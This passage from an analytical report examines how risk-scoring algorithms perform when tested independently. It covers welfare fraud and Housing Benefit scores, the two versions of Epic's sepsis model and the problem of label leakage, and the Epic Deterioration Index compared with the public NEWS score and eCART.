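The monthly lists also kept claims that a council had already reviewed. In the pilot, the average error was £34 a week and the average overpayment £1,362, so a typical error had probably run for about 40 weeks. After a review corrects an old error, the next review can find only changes from the past year, even though the claimant's score stays much the same. This could have lowered the rate in later years, but it can't explain why the rate was already 37% in the first year.

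The most likely explanation is therefore that the mix of claimants changed, and that a label counting harmless changes as risk made the problem worse. Hit rates for each type of claim would show whether this is right, but none appear to be public. The live figures may even be too high, because the department let councils count a review as successful if the claimant didn't reply and lost the benefit, or if the award changed for any reason while the review was open.

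In 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions stopped requiring councils to follow the order of the scores. Its *A7/2025 Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* (2025) attributes this to a change in the caseload, which by then consisted mainly of pensioners, and tells councils to use local knowledge instead. Its *A2/2026* (2026) keeps the same rule for 2026–27.

### Outcomes known only for investigated people

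A welfare office learns whether someone broke the rules only if it investigates them, whereas a court can eventually find out whether police rearrested any defendant it released. The office doesn't know whether the people it never investigated broke the rules, and it is a mistake to treat them as honest or to assume that they resemble the people investigated.

The distortion was large in Rotterdam, where about half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random sample. The training data combined that sample with people chosen through earlier scores, anonymous tips and themed checks on groups such as young men in one neighbourhood. Braun and colleagues point out that such a mixture can create a false pattern even if nobody intends to discriminate.

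Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, and 20% of welfare recipients in each have an unreported change. In North, the city investigates 100 people after tips and finds 50 cases. In South, it investigates 100 people in a themed check and finds 20. In the city's records, the rate is now 50% in North and 20% in South, so a model trained on them will rate people in North as far riskier, even though the true rate is the same in both districts.

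If the city then sends its next 200 investigations to North without any tips, it will find about 40 cases there and none in South. Its records will contain 90 cases from North and 20 from South, which looks like confirmation. The measured rate in North will fall to 30%, so retraining would correct part of the error. But the city will learn nothing more about South.

As with California's fraud flags, an agency has no outcomes for the people its score did not pick, so it cannot tell how many cases the score missed or compare the score with a method that would have picked different people. Random audits are the remedy, and Rotterdam's model can be compared with a baseline only because the city carried them out.

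Amsterdam's label was also weak because staff judged which cases were "worth investigating", and the city admitted that this was open to interpretation. A model trained on such decisions, like one trained on foster care placements in Allegheny, may only learn the agency's habits, and would then be unlikely to outperform its caseworkers.

Britain avoided part of the problem because the DWP had monthly records of changes for every claim, not only those under review. But a change appears in those records only if the claimant reports it or the council finds it, so a claimant who reports every rise in pay looks riskier than one who hides a rise.

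Britain's DWP may now have the data to check whether pensioners' claims with high scores contain more errors than those with low scores. Since April 2025 it has funded councils to review almost every standard pension-age claim, 368,104 in the first year, regardless of score, and the monthly file still includes a score for each claim. The results would come too late for the working-age claimants who have moved to Universal Credit.

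## The Epic Sepsis Model before and after independent testing

Like Amsterdam's fraud model, a model trained on hospital records may end up copying staff. The records include the tests and drugs that doctors order once they suspect an illness, so a model that uses those orders can seem to predict the illness when it only reflects the doctors' suspicion. There is good evidence that this happened with version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is made by the medical records software company Epic Systems (not the privacy group EPIC).

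### Sepsis and version 1

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found mortality was about 4% higher for each hour treatment was delayed. But the early signs are vague. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), says it can be really hard to tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care.

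Hospitals have another reason to buy a warning system, because US health agencies judge them on sepsis. But a warning helps the patient mainly if it reaches staff before they have started to act.

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. Healthcare Innovation reports that the company built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a logistic regression, like the two-variable formula for reoffending, but it has many more inputs, including laboratory results and medication. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Epic suggested setting the threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

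### The 2021 test at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested version 1 of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. As mentioned at the start, the model's AUROC in this test was 0.63, compared with Epic's figure of 0.76 to 0.83.

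At the threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, a PPV of 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, giving a sensitivity of 33%. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 460 cases. A flag multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 1.9, only slightly more than a flag from Rotterdam's fraud model did for rule-breaking.

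The model looked worse when compared with current staff practice. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients with sepsis whom it flagged. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 flagged hospitalisations. Since a delay can kill, a hospital might accept 38 quick checks to find one such patient, but this would be much harder to justify if each alert interrupted a doctor.

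Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find* (2021). Tuning could have cut the number of alerts, but version 1 had fixed weights, so a hospital could change little besides the threshold and who received the alerts, and neither affects the AUROC.

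Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts.

### How a model can repeat a doctor's suspicion

Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It had set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh explained to the University of Michigan that this trained the model to predict the cases clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise them. Hospitals most need warnings about the cases that clinicians miss.

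The model's inputs also included antibiotics. Suppose a patient arrives at noon with a fever. At 2 pm a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics and a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. The new orders raise the score, and an alert appears at 2:15. At 4 pm the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A test that counts any alert before 4 pm as a success will credit this one with nearly two hours' warning, even though the doctor had already acted. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the outcome has leaked into the inputs.

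Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of version 1's performance depended on such late predictions. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 4.9% of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. (Lactate in the blood can rise when organs are short of oxygen.) The researchers calculated the model's performance three times, each time cutting off the scores at an earlier point:

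| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row can't be used to judge an early warning because it includes scores from after sepsis had begun. In the bottom row, the PPV equals the base rate, so before doctors acted, a patient with an alert was no more likely to have sepsis than a patient picked at random.

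Besides leakage, the fall may also reflect a harder task, because a record contains less information early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple logistic regression from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out doctors' orders. It scored 0.60 before patients met the criteria and 0.51 before treatment. Its score fell by 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, which suggests that more than half of the fall in Epic's score came from the harder task and the rest from reliance on orders. This split is rough because the two models also differ in other ways.

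The simple regression, which also serves as a baseline, performed about as well as the commercial product before patients met the sepsis criteria and better than it before treatment began. But an AUROC of 0.51 is also barely better than chance. On this evidence, nobody had shown that routine data could be used to detect sepsis at Michigan before doctors suspected it.

The method may have somewhat understated both models' performance. It used each patient's highest score, and patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours, which gave them more than 250 chances to score high, while half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within about five hours. This could help explain an AUROC below 0.5, which would otherwise mean that patients with sepsis tended to score lower than the rest.

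### Version 1 in other hospitals

The model's alerts also often came late at two county emergency departments in Houston, where Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits for *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Staff received an alert in 4.9% of visits, and those visits included 41% of sepsis cases, far more than chance would give. But half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The positive predictive value was 31% for sepsis at any point in the visit and only 7.6% for sepsis in the six hours after the alert.

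The model's performance also varied a lot between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The study linked these differences to the patients each hospital treats, including how common sepsis is among them.

The best evidence for version 1 comes from a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. MetroHealth reported that when staff could see the alerts, patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who had usual care. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as to doctors and nurses.

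This contradicts the Michigan results less than it seems to. An alert that adds no information may still prompt a busy team to act on a suspicion it already has, or get a pharmacist to prepare the drug. A poor AUROC doesn't prove an alert is useless, though a hospital might get the same prompt from a much simpler rule. Other hospitals also can't count on the benefit, since Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

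Another hospital study found much larger gains, with the odds of death from sepsis 44% lower after the alerts began. Dutta and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this result. The study compared patients before and after the alerts began and identified sepsis by billing codes. A campaign against sepsis tends to make staff record milder cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if care doesn't improve.

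A vendor's model for children shows the same mixture of weak prediction and some improvement in care. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that the model predicted sepsis less well in two emergency departments than the vendor had reported. Yet after the model was introduced, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner. Deaths fell from 6% to 4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

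### What Epic changed in version 2

Epic released version 2 in 2022. STAT obtained documents showing that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis starts (*Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*). The new definition, Sepsis-3, requires both a suspected infection and a measurable decline in organ function. Epic replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees like those in Rotterdam's model. It also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it.

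These changes address much of the criticism of version 1, but they don't rule out leakage. Dutta and colleagues list medication among version 2's inputs. Sepsis-3 also depends on clinicians, because hospitals usually identify a suspected infection by an order for a culture and antibiotics. If doctors never noticed or treated a case, the test counts that patient as not having sepsis.

#### Four health systems

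Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of the model in 2026 on 227,091 encounters, all at sites that had first adjusted it to their own patients. They also recorded version 1's scores for the same patients in the background, which allowed a direct comparison of the two versions.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
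| AUROC before clinicians first acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PPV at 60% sensitivity | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on these patients and a PPV of 7 to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, so it doesn't depend on those orders the way version 1 did. In the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted.

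These AUROCs roughly match the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic claimed. Wong and colleagues got Epic's figures from two of its employees in an online meeting, so outsiders can't easily check how the company calculated them.

The bottom row of the table qualifies the good results. Version 2 doesn't give reliable scores in the first hour unless the hospital has the result of a complete blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before that result was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model catches 60% of the remaining cases, it catches about 42% of all cases there and between 48% and 54% at the other sites. Many of the excluded patients were already very ill when they arrived, so nobody could have given much warning, but a hospital that expects the model to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases is still expecting too much.

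Live alerts could have inflated these results. However, the researchers found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect less likely. Two further tests, at Mass General Brigham and Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts, avoided the problem by running the model in silent mode.

### One model under three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, then tested it on 198,494 later ones at the system's nine hospitals. They calculated the results under three official or widely used definitions of sepsis. One, SEP-1, which the US government uses for hospital quality reporting, requires signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse, together with organ dysfunction. Another, the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed to track sepsis nationally,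 requires organ dysfunction and several days of antibiotics.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 7% | 4.5 hours |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11% | 3.4 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 6% | 1.4 hours |

The PPVs are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity. The patients and scores were the same throughout, so changing the definition of sepsis alone moved the AUROC by 0.09, more than the width of the range Epic had claimed, which Dutta and colleagues give as 0.84 to 0.88. SEP-1 has the highest AUROC, but Sepsis-3 has the highest PPV, partly because it classifies more than twice as many patients as septic.

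Timing probably accounts for some of the difference in AUROC. The median time from arrival to sepsis onset was 1.7 hours under the Adult Sepsis Event definition and 5.8 hours under SEP-1. In the first 1.7 hours, the patient's record held little data for the model to use.

Different definitions of sepsis also help to explain the dispute over version 1. Dutta and colleagues cite an independent study that identified sepsis by billing codes, as Epic did, and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, the top of Epic's range. Part of the gap at Michigan therefore came from disagreement about what the model should predict. Epic's figure was defensible under its own definition but of little use to a hospital that wanted to catch sepsis early.

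#### Easy cases and early cases

The AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3 covers everyone who came to the hospitals, and 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Most of these patients were easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom the decision is harder, the AUROC was 0.75. The 2021 Michigan test included only hospitalised patients, so its 0.63 for version 1 isn't directly comparable with the headline figures for version 2. The side-by-side test at the four health systems is better evidence that version 2 is an improvement.

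Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test and concluded that performance before treatment did not significantly degrade. That holds for scores from before the first antibiotics or blood culture. But with only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure of precision rose at the same time, so the mix of patients had probably changed too, and leakage may not explain the fall. At the four health systems, the same kind of restriction made almost no difference. Version 2 clearly retains far more of its performance than version 1 did, but it is less certain how much it retains before the first sign that clinicians suspect sepsis.

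False alarms remained common. At the balanced threshold for Sepsis-3, the model caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, and staff would have to assess nearly nine patients to find one with sepsis. No threshold gave a PPV above 50%. The model had a positive net benefit only if the hospital regarded a false alarm as much less harmful than a missed case. That judgment may be reasonable if an alert leads to a nurse's check, but not if it leads straight to antibiotics.

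### Why Tufts found both 0.86 and 0.62

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports two very different AUROCs for version 2 of the model at Tufts Medicine. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the general version, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations, 3.3% of which involved sepsis.

For the higher figure, 0.86, the researchers counted each hospitalisation as one case. They used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else.

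The lower figure, 0.62, comes from counting each prediction as a case. Starting two hours after admission, the researchers took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They repeated this every hour, calculated an AUROC each time, and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

Three invented patients show how the figures can diverge:

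- Ana develops sepsis 30 hours after admission. Her score is 40 at hour 3, then stays near 10 until it reaches 28 at hour 29.
- Ben doesn't develop sepsis. He goes home after five hours, and his highest score is 12.
- Carl doesn't develop sepsis either. He stays for a week with a score of about 20, and his highest is 26.

The patient-level test uses a score of 28 for Ana, 12 for Ben and 26 for Carl. Ana ranks above both men, so the result is perfect. Her score of 40 at hour 3 doesn't count against the model because it came more than eight hours before the sepsis.

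In the prediction-level test, that 40 counts as a false alarm because no sepsis followed within eight hours. At hour 24, Ana is six hours from sepsis, but her score is 10 and Carl's is 20, so the model ranks them in the wrong order. Ben has gone home, so he is no longer there as an easy comparison. The model ranks Ana above Carl only near the end.

#### The case for each measure

The patient-level measure suits a hospital that wants to know whether the model will flag a patient at least once in time to help. The model doesn't need to be right every 15 minutes, because one good alert may be enough to put someone on a watchlist. Most clinical studies use this measure, which also makes their results easier to compare.

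Ward staff can't choose scores this way because the eight-hour window depends on when sepsis began, which they don't know in advance. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this selection inflates the AUROC, because the test discards false alarms from patients who later develop sepsis, and because patients without sepsis often leave too soon to have many false alarms. At Tufts, the median stay for patients without sepsis was under five hours.

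Wong and colleagues' data fit that argument. The AUROC was highest at Emory and MetroHealth, where patients without sepsis typically stayed for about five hours, and lowest at Michigan and Oregon, where they stayed for 17 to 24 hours. Four sites are too few to settle the question, and the researchers offer another explanation, which is that Michigan and Oregon treat more complex patients. The effect of length of stay also reverses in a group of long-stay patients, as in Kamran's test, where patients without sepsis had more time to reach a high score than patients with sepsis.

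Prediction-level testing is closer to what staff experience because it compares each score with what happens next. But the result depends heavily on the choice of time windows and is harder to relate to a patient's care. Tufts's version also starts two hours after admission, so it gives little weight to the first 12 hours, when 72% of the sepsis there began.

The 0.62 is also unusually low for this kind of test. With a 12-hour window, the four health systems had prediction-level AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85, and Mass General Brigham had 0.84 with an eight-hour window. Those sites had trained the model locally, which may have helped. The method of calculating the AUROC probably matters too. Tufts compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay, while the other studies appear to have pooled all hours. Pooling makes the task easier because a model can raise its AUROC by giving higher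 scores on the first day, when sepsis is more likely, than on the fifth.

Local training can't explain all of the improvement over version 1, because the untrained model's patient-level AUROC at Tufts was as good as the trained model's at Michigan and Oregon. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new definition, the new type of model or the local data, because no study tested these changes separately.

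A hospital deciding whether its staff could handle the alerts would find the number of false alarms more useful than either AUROC. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommended for an initial evaluation, Tufts would have had about six false alarms for every true one when counting patients, and 24 when counting predictions. The first ratio roughly indicates how many patients staff would assess needlessly, and the second how often alerts would interrupt them if nothing limited repeats.

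Hospitals usually limit repeat alerts by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts. At Tufts, however, the same mute lowered the prediction-level AUROC to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alarm early in their stay, which then muted the later, correct alert. In the example, a mute triggered by an alert for Ana at hour 3 would have ended long before hour 29, but it would have hidden a real warning at hour 10. A hospital therefore needs to test the model with its own muting rule in place.

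### Hospitals still using version 1

Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 health care organisations were using version 1 in May 2025 and 78 were using version 2. Wong and colleagues reported that by August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 and more than 100 still used version 1. That was four years after the Michigan test and almost three years after Epic released version 2.

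Switching to version 2 takes some work. Mass General Brigham had to match the model's inputs to its own records and train the model on five months of data before testing it. But at the four health systems, version 2's PPV was roughly twice version 1's at the same sensitivity, so staff would assess about half as many patients for each case they caught.

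## The Epic Deterioration Index against a public bedside score

Epic also makes the Deterioration Index, a general warning score for any decline serious enough to need intensive care, whether or not sepsis is the cause. Kamran and colleagues had to build their own simple baseline for sepsis, but hospitals have used a public score for general deterioration since 2012.

### How the two scores work

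The Royal College of Physicians created the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) so that British hospitals would all score patients the same way. NHS England now requires an updated version, NEWS2, in ambulances and acute hospitals, according to *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*. A nurse makes seven observations, gives each up to three points and adds the points. The total ranges from 0 to 20, where 5 signals moderate risk and 7 signals high risk.

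Here is the score for an invented patient:

| Observation | Reading | Range that scores 0 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 12–20 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 96% or more | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | Yes | No | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 | 111–219 | 0 |
| Pulse | 104 | 51–90 | 1 |
| Temperature | 38.4°C | 36.1–38.0°C | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

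None of these readings is alarming by itself, but together they put the patient at high risk.

NEWS is a fairly easy baseline to beat. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that NEWS2 was based on expert opinion, leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, and produces many false positives.

Epic's index uses 31 clinical measures and gives a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. It is an ordinal logistic regression, which predicts outcomes ranked by severity. Epic trained it to predict death within 38 hours or an escalation of care within 12 hours, such as a move to intensive care or a call to an emergency team. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*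 (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) reports that hundreds of hospitals have adopted the index since 2017.

### The comparison at Yale New Haven

Edelson and colleagues compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven campuses of the Yale New Haven Health System between 2019 and 2023. The public scores were NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The commercial scores were Epic's index, the Rothman Index and eCART, a machine-learning model. The outcome was death on a ward or a transfer from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours of a score, and 4.6% of stays included such an event.

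Epic's index updates more often than the other scores, so the researchers paired each of its values with the latest available value of every other score. They then repeatedly sampled one random moment from each stay so that long stays did not dominate the results.

| Score | AUROC | PPV, moderate risk | PPV, high risk | Median warning, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 11 hours |
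| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 1 hour |

NEWS had a higher AUROC than Epic's index at all seven campuses. NEWS matched the Rothman Index on AUROC but had a higher PPV at both thresholds.

#### Why the thresholds had to match

As in the invented agency, a score can look more precise because a higher threshold makes it flag fewer cases. Epic's index had a PPV of 14.5% at a threshold of 54, compared with 9.5% for NEWS at a threshold of 5. But at those thresholds, Epic's index flagged 24% of the moments that came before a deterioration, while NEWS flagged 52%.

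For the moderate-risk comparison, the researchers chose the threshold for each other score that brought its sensitivity closest to that of NEWS at a threshold of 5. For Epic's index, this was 41. With sensitivity about equal, any difference in PPV comes from false alarms. In 10,000 randomly chosen moments, NEWS and Epic's index would each correctly flag about 57, but NEWS would raise about 540 false alarms and Epic's index about 830. eCART would raise about 270.

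The high-risk comparison matched the two scores on specificity instead, so both wrongly flagged about the same share of moments that did not precede a deterioration. NEWS had a sensitivity of 32%, compared with 24% for Epic's index.

#### How large the difference is for staff

The gap is much smaller when whole stays are counted instead of moments. At the moderate threshold, NEWS flagged 115,301 stays at least once and caught 14,055 of the 16,693 deteriorations. Epic's index flagged 121,471 and caught 13,685. NEWS still did better, but it flagged only 5% fewer stays and caught only 3% more deteriorations.

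The two scores flagged a similar number of patients, but Epic's index was above its threshold more often (8.9% of moments, compared with 6.0% for NEWS). The advantage of NEWS would therefore matter most on a ward where alerts repeat while a score stays high.

At the high-risk threshold, the median warning time was one hour for Epic's index and eight hours for NEWS. The one-hour figure mostly reflects missed cases, not slower warnings for the same patients. Each missed deterioration counted as zero hours of warning, and Epic's index missed 46% of deteriorations, compared with 33% for NEWS, so its median was bound to be close to zero. It also flagged 13,495 fewer stays than NEWS, so a hospital could get earlier warnings by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. At the moderate threshold, both scores had a median warning time of 31 hours.

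### Could the researchers' interests have affected the ranking?

Dana Edelson, who led the study, and Matthew Churpek, who worked on the statistics, each have a patent for the eCART model. Edelson also owns shares in AgileMD, the company behind it. Edelson and colleagues disclose these ties. A grant from the US National Institutes of Health paid for the work.

The ties matter most for eCART's result. eCART had an advantage because its developers had trained it to predict the outcome the study used.

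They had less reason to favour NEWS, since a hospital that is happy with a free score has no need to buy eCART. But they could gain from a poor result for Epic, a direct competitor whose index is built into the records software that many hospitals already use. NEWS has a fixed formula and fixed thresholds, which leaves little room to bias the comparison. The choice of outcome could still matter, because Epic's index was also trained to predict calls to emergency teams, which the Yale study did not count.

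The way the scores were calculated may also have biased the comparison. The hospitals had produced the Epic and Rothman scores live, while the researchers calculated NEWS and eCART afterwards from stored records, which may include later corrections by staff. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, measured this effect for eCART and found an AUROC of 0.825 from stored records and 0.817 live. A similar effect on NEWS would explain less than half of NEWS's 0.021 lead over Epic's index, but correcting for it would put the Rothman Index slightly ahead of NEWS.

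#### The opposite result at Michigan

An earlier study at the University of Michigan put the two scores in the reverse order. Cummings, Ansari and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, compared them on 21,740 stays by patients without COVID-19 and 607 by patients with it:

| Patients and method | Epic's index | NEWS |
|---|---|---|
| Without COVID-19, each score counted | 0.763 | 0.745 |
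| Without COVID-19, highest score per stay | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| With COVID-19, each score counted | 0.803 | 0.746 |
| With COVID-19, highest score per stay | 0.802 | 0.773 |

The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance, but even there Epic's index did clearly better on a measure that averages PPV over all levels of sensitivity. The researchers had also built a rival model, which beat both scores, so they had no obvious reason to favour Epic.

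Edelson and colleagues mention two more studies, at Michigan and Vanderbilt University, in which Epic's index appeared to do better than NEWS. They offer a possible explanation for the Vanderbilt result, which is that the study counted calls to a rapid response team as deterioration, and clinicians may have called the team because they saw a high Epic score.

The Yale study is much larger than the Michigan one, but its size doesn't show which score would do better in a hospital with different patients or a different definition of deterioration. Overall, the evidence suggests that the two scores perform about equally well, although Epic's index uses 31 measures and NEWS uses only seven.

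### Accuracy in silent mode and the value of a warning

At Yale, staff could see Epic's scores, which may have changed what happened to patients. Byrd and colleagues avoided this problem by running the index in silent mode at eight hospitals in and around Minnesota in 2021. The AUROC was 0.759 when they counted each score and 0.685 when they counted only the highest score per stay. At a threshold that caught half the cases, the PPV was 2.1%, so staff would have had to check about 48 high scores to find one that preceded a deterioration. The study did not test NEWS, which is free, so it can't show whether NEWS would have done better.

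A vendor's performance figure can depend heavily on how it is calculated. Epic first reported an average AUROC of 0.801, based on whole hospital stays. In late 2022 it switched to counting each score, which was closer to what clinicians experience, and the figure fell to 0.710. In Minnesota, the same change raised the AUROC.

Even an accurate warning may come too late to help. Byrd and colleagues reviewed a small sample of records and judged that 23 of 43 deteriorations were clearly not preventable and another 16 were unlikely to be.

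Results from Stanford's hospital are more encouraging. When a patient's score reached 65, an alert prompted the nurse and doctor to meet and go through a checklist. According to Edelson and colleagues, patients who crossed that threshold appeared less likely to need an escalation of care than those who did not. The benefit may have come from the meeting, which a NEWS score could also have triggered. The threshold was also high, and at Yale it would have caught only 30% of deteriorations.

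### Epic's other models

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Northwell Health in New York, pooled the independent tests of Epic's models. It covers 22 studies, 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. The table gives AUROCs, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

| Epic model | Epic's figure | Independent tests, pooled |
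|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.80 (0.75–0.84) | 0.79 (0.76–0.80) |
| Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 (0.73–0.74) | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) |

Epic's models for sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care performed below the intervals Epic had reported. The Deterioration Index did not, and its pooled performance essentially matched Epic's claim, although its advantage over NEWS was small at best. However, the pooled figure excludes the Minnesota test, and Epic's figure of 0.80 predates its change of method.

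The three shortfalls differ in seriousness. The readmission model's AUROC was only 0.03 below Epic's figure, and some of the tests used unusual groups, such as patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home, for whom it was 0.51. At three Duke University hospitals, the model's AUROC was 0.72 to 0.76, about what Epic had reported. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only cancer patients, who are harder to rank because many are seriously ill. But in the third, which covered more than 200,000 people aged 65 or over, the AUROC was 0.82, still well below 0.89.

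The pooled averages are also a poor guide for any one hospital. For every model, at least 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between sites or studies rather than chance. Individual results for the Deterioration Index ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals run a model silently on their own patients before using it.

Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and that hospitals can adapt some of its current models to their own patients. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson cited the successful test of the new sepsis model at four health systems and said the call for local validation matched Epic's guidance to customers. This is a fair defence of the current sepsis model, but the quoted statement gives no new results for the readmission or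 end-of-life models and doesn't help hospitals that still use the older versions.

### Complex models that did well

eCART is proprietary and far more complex than NEWS. It combines 97 inputs in gradient-boosted trees, the same method as the second version of Epic's sepsis model. Yet it beat NEWS at every Yale campus, by 0.054 to 0.085. Churpek and colleagues had trained it on patients in Illinois, then tested it on nearly 1.8 million admissions to 21 hospitals in other states. Its AUROC was 0.834, compared with 0.766 for NEWS. The two studies probably share some hospitals and both come from eCART's developers, so a test by people with no stake in the product would be stronger evidence. Still, the lead is too large and too consistent for the difference between live and stored records to explain.

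Sepsis Watch, a model developed at Duke, also kept its accuracy at another health system. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments run by Summa Health in Ohio, where its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. However, the summary of results includes no comparison with a simple score, and emergency visits include many patients who are easy to rank as low-risk. The test also wasn't independent. According to *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* (2024), an earlier version of the study, the team included employees of Cohere Med and Duke staff who had written software licensed to that company.

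These results count against the idea that models fail because they are commercial or complex. eCART's history is further evidence. An earlier version, a logistic regression from the same developers, had an AUROC of 0.775 in the 21-hospital test, barely above NEWS. The new version added trends over time, such as a patient's highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours. NEWS gives the same points every time to patients whose readings are abnormal but stable, for example because of chronic kidney disease. Edelson and colleagues think trends help to prevent false alarms about such patients.

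Being simple and public does not guarantee that a score performs well. MEWS had the lowest AUROC at Yale, 0.757, so a hospital that compared Epic's index only with MEWS could have concluded from the AUROCs that the index clearly outperformed free scores.

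## Health algorithms that predict or reduce cost

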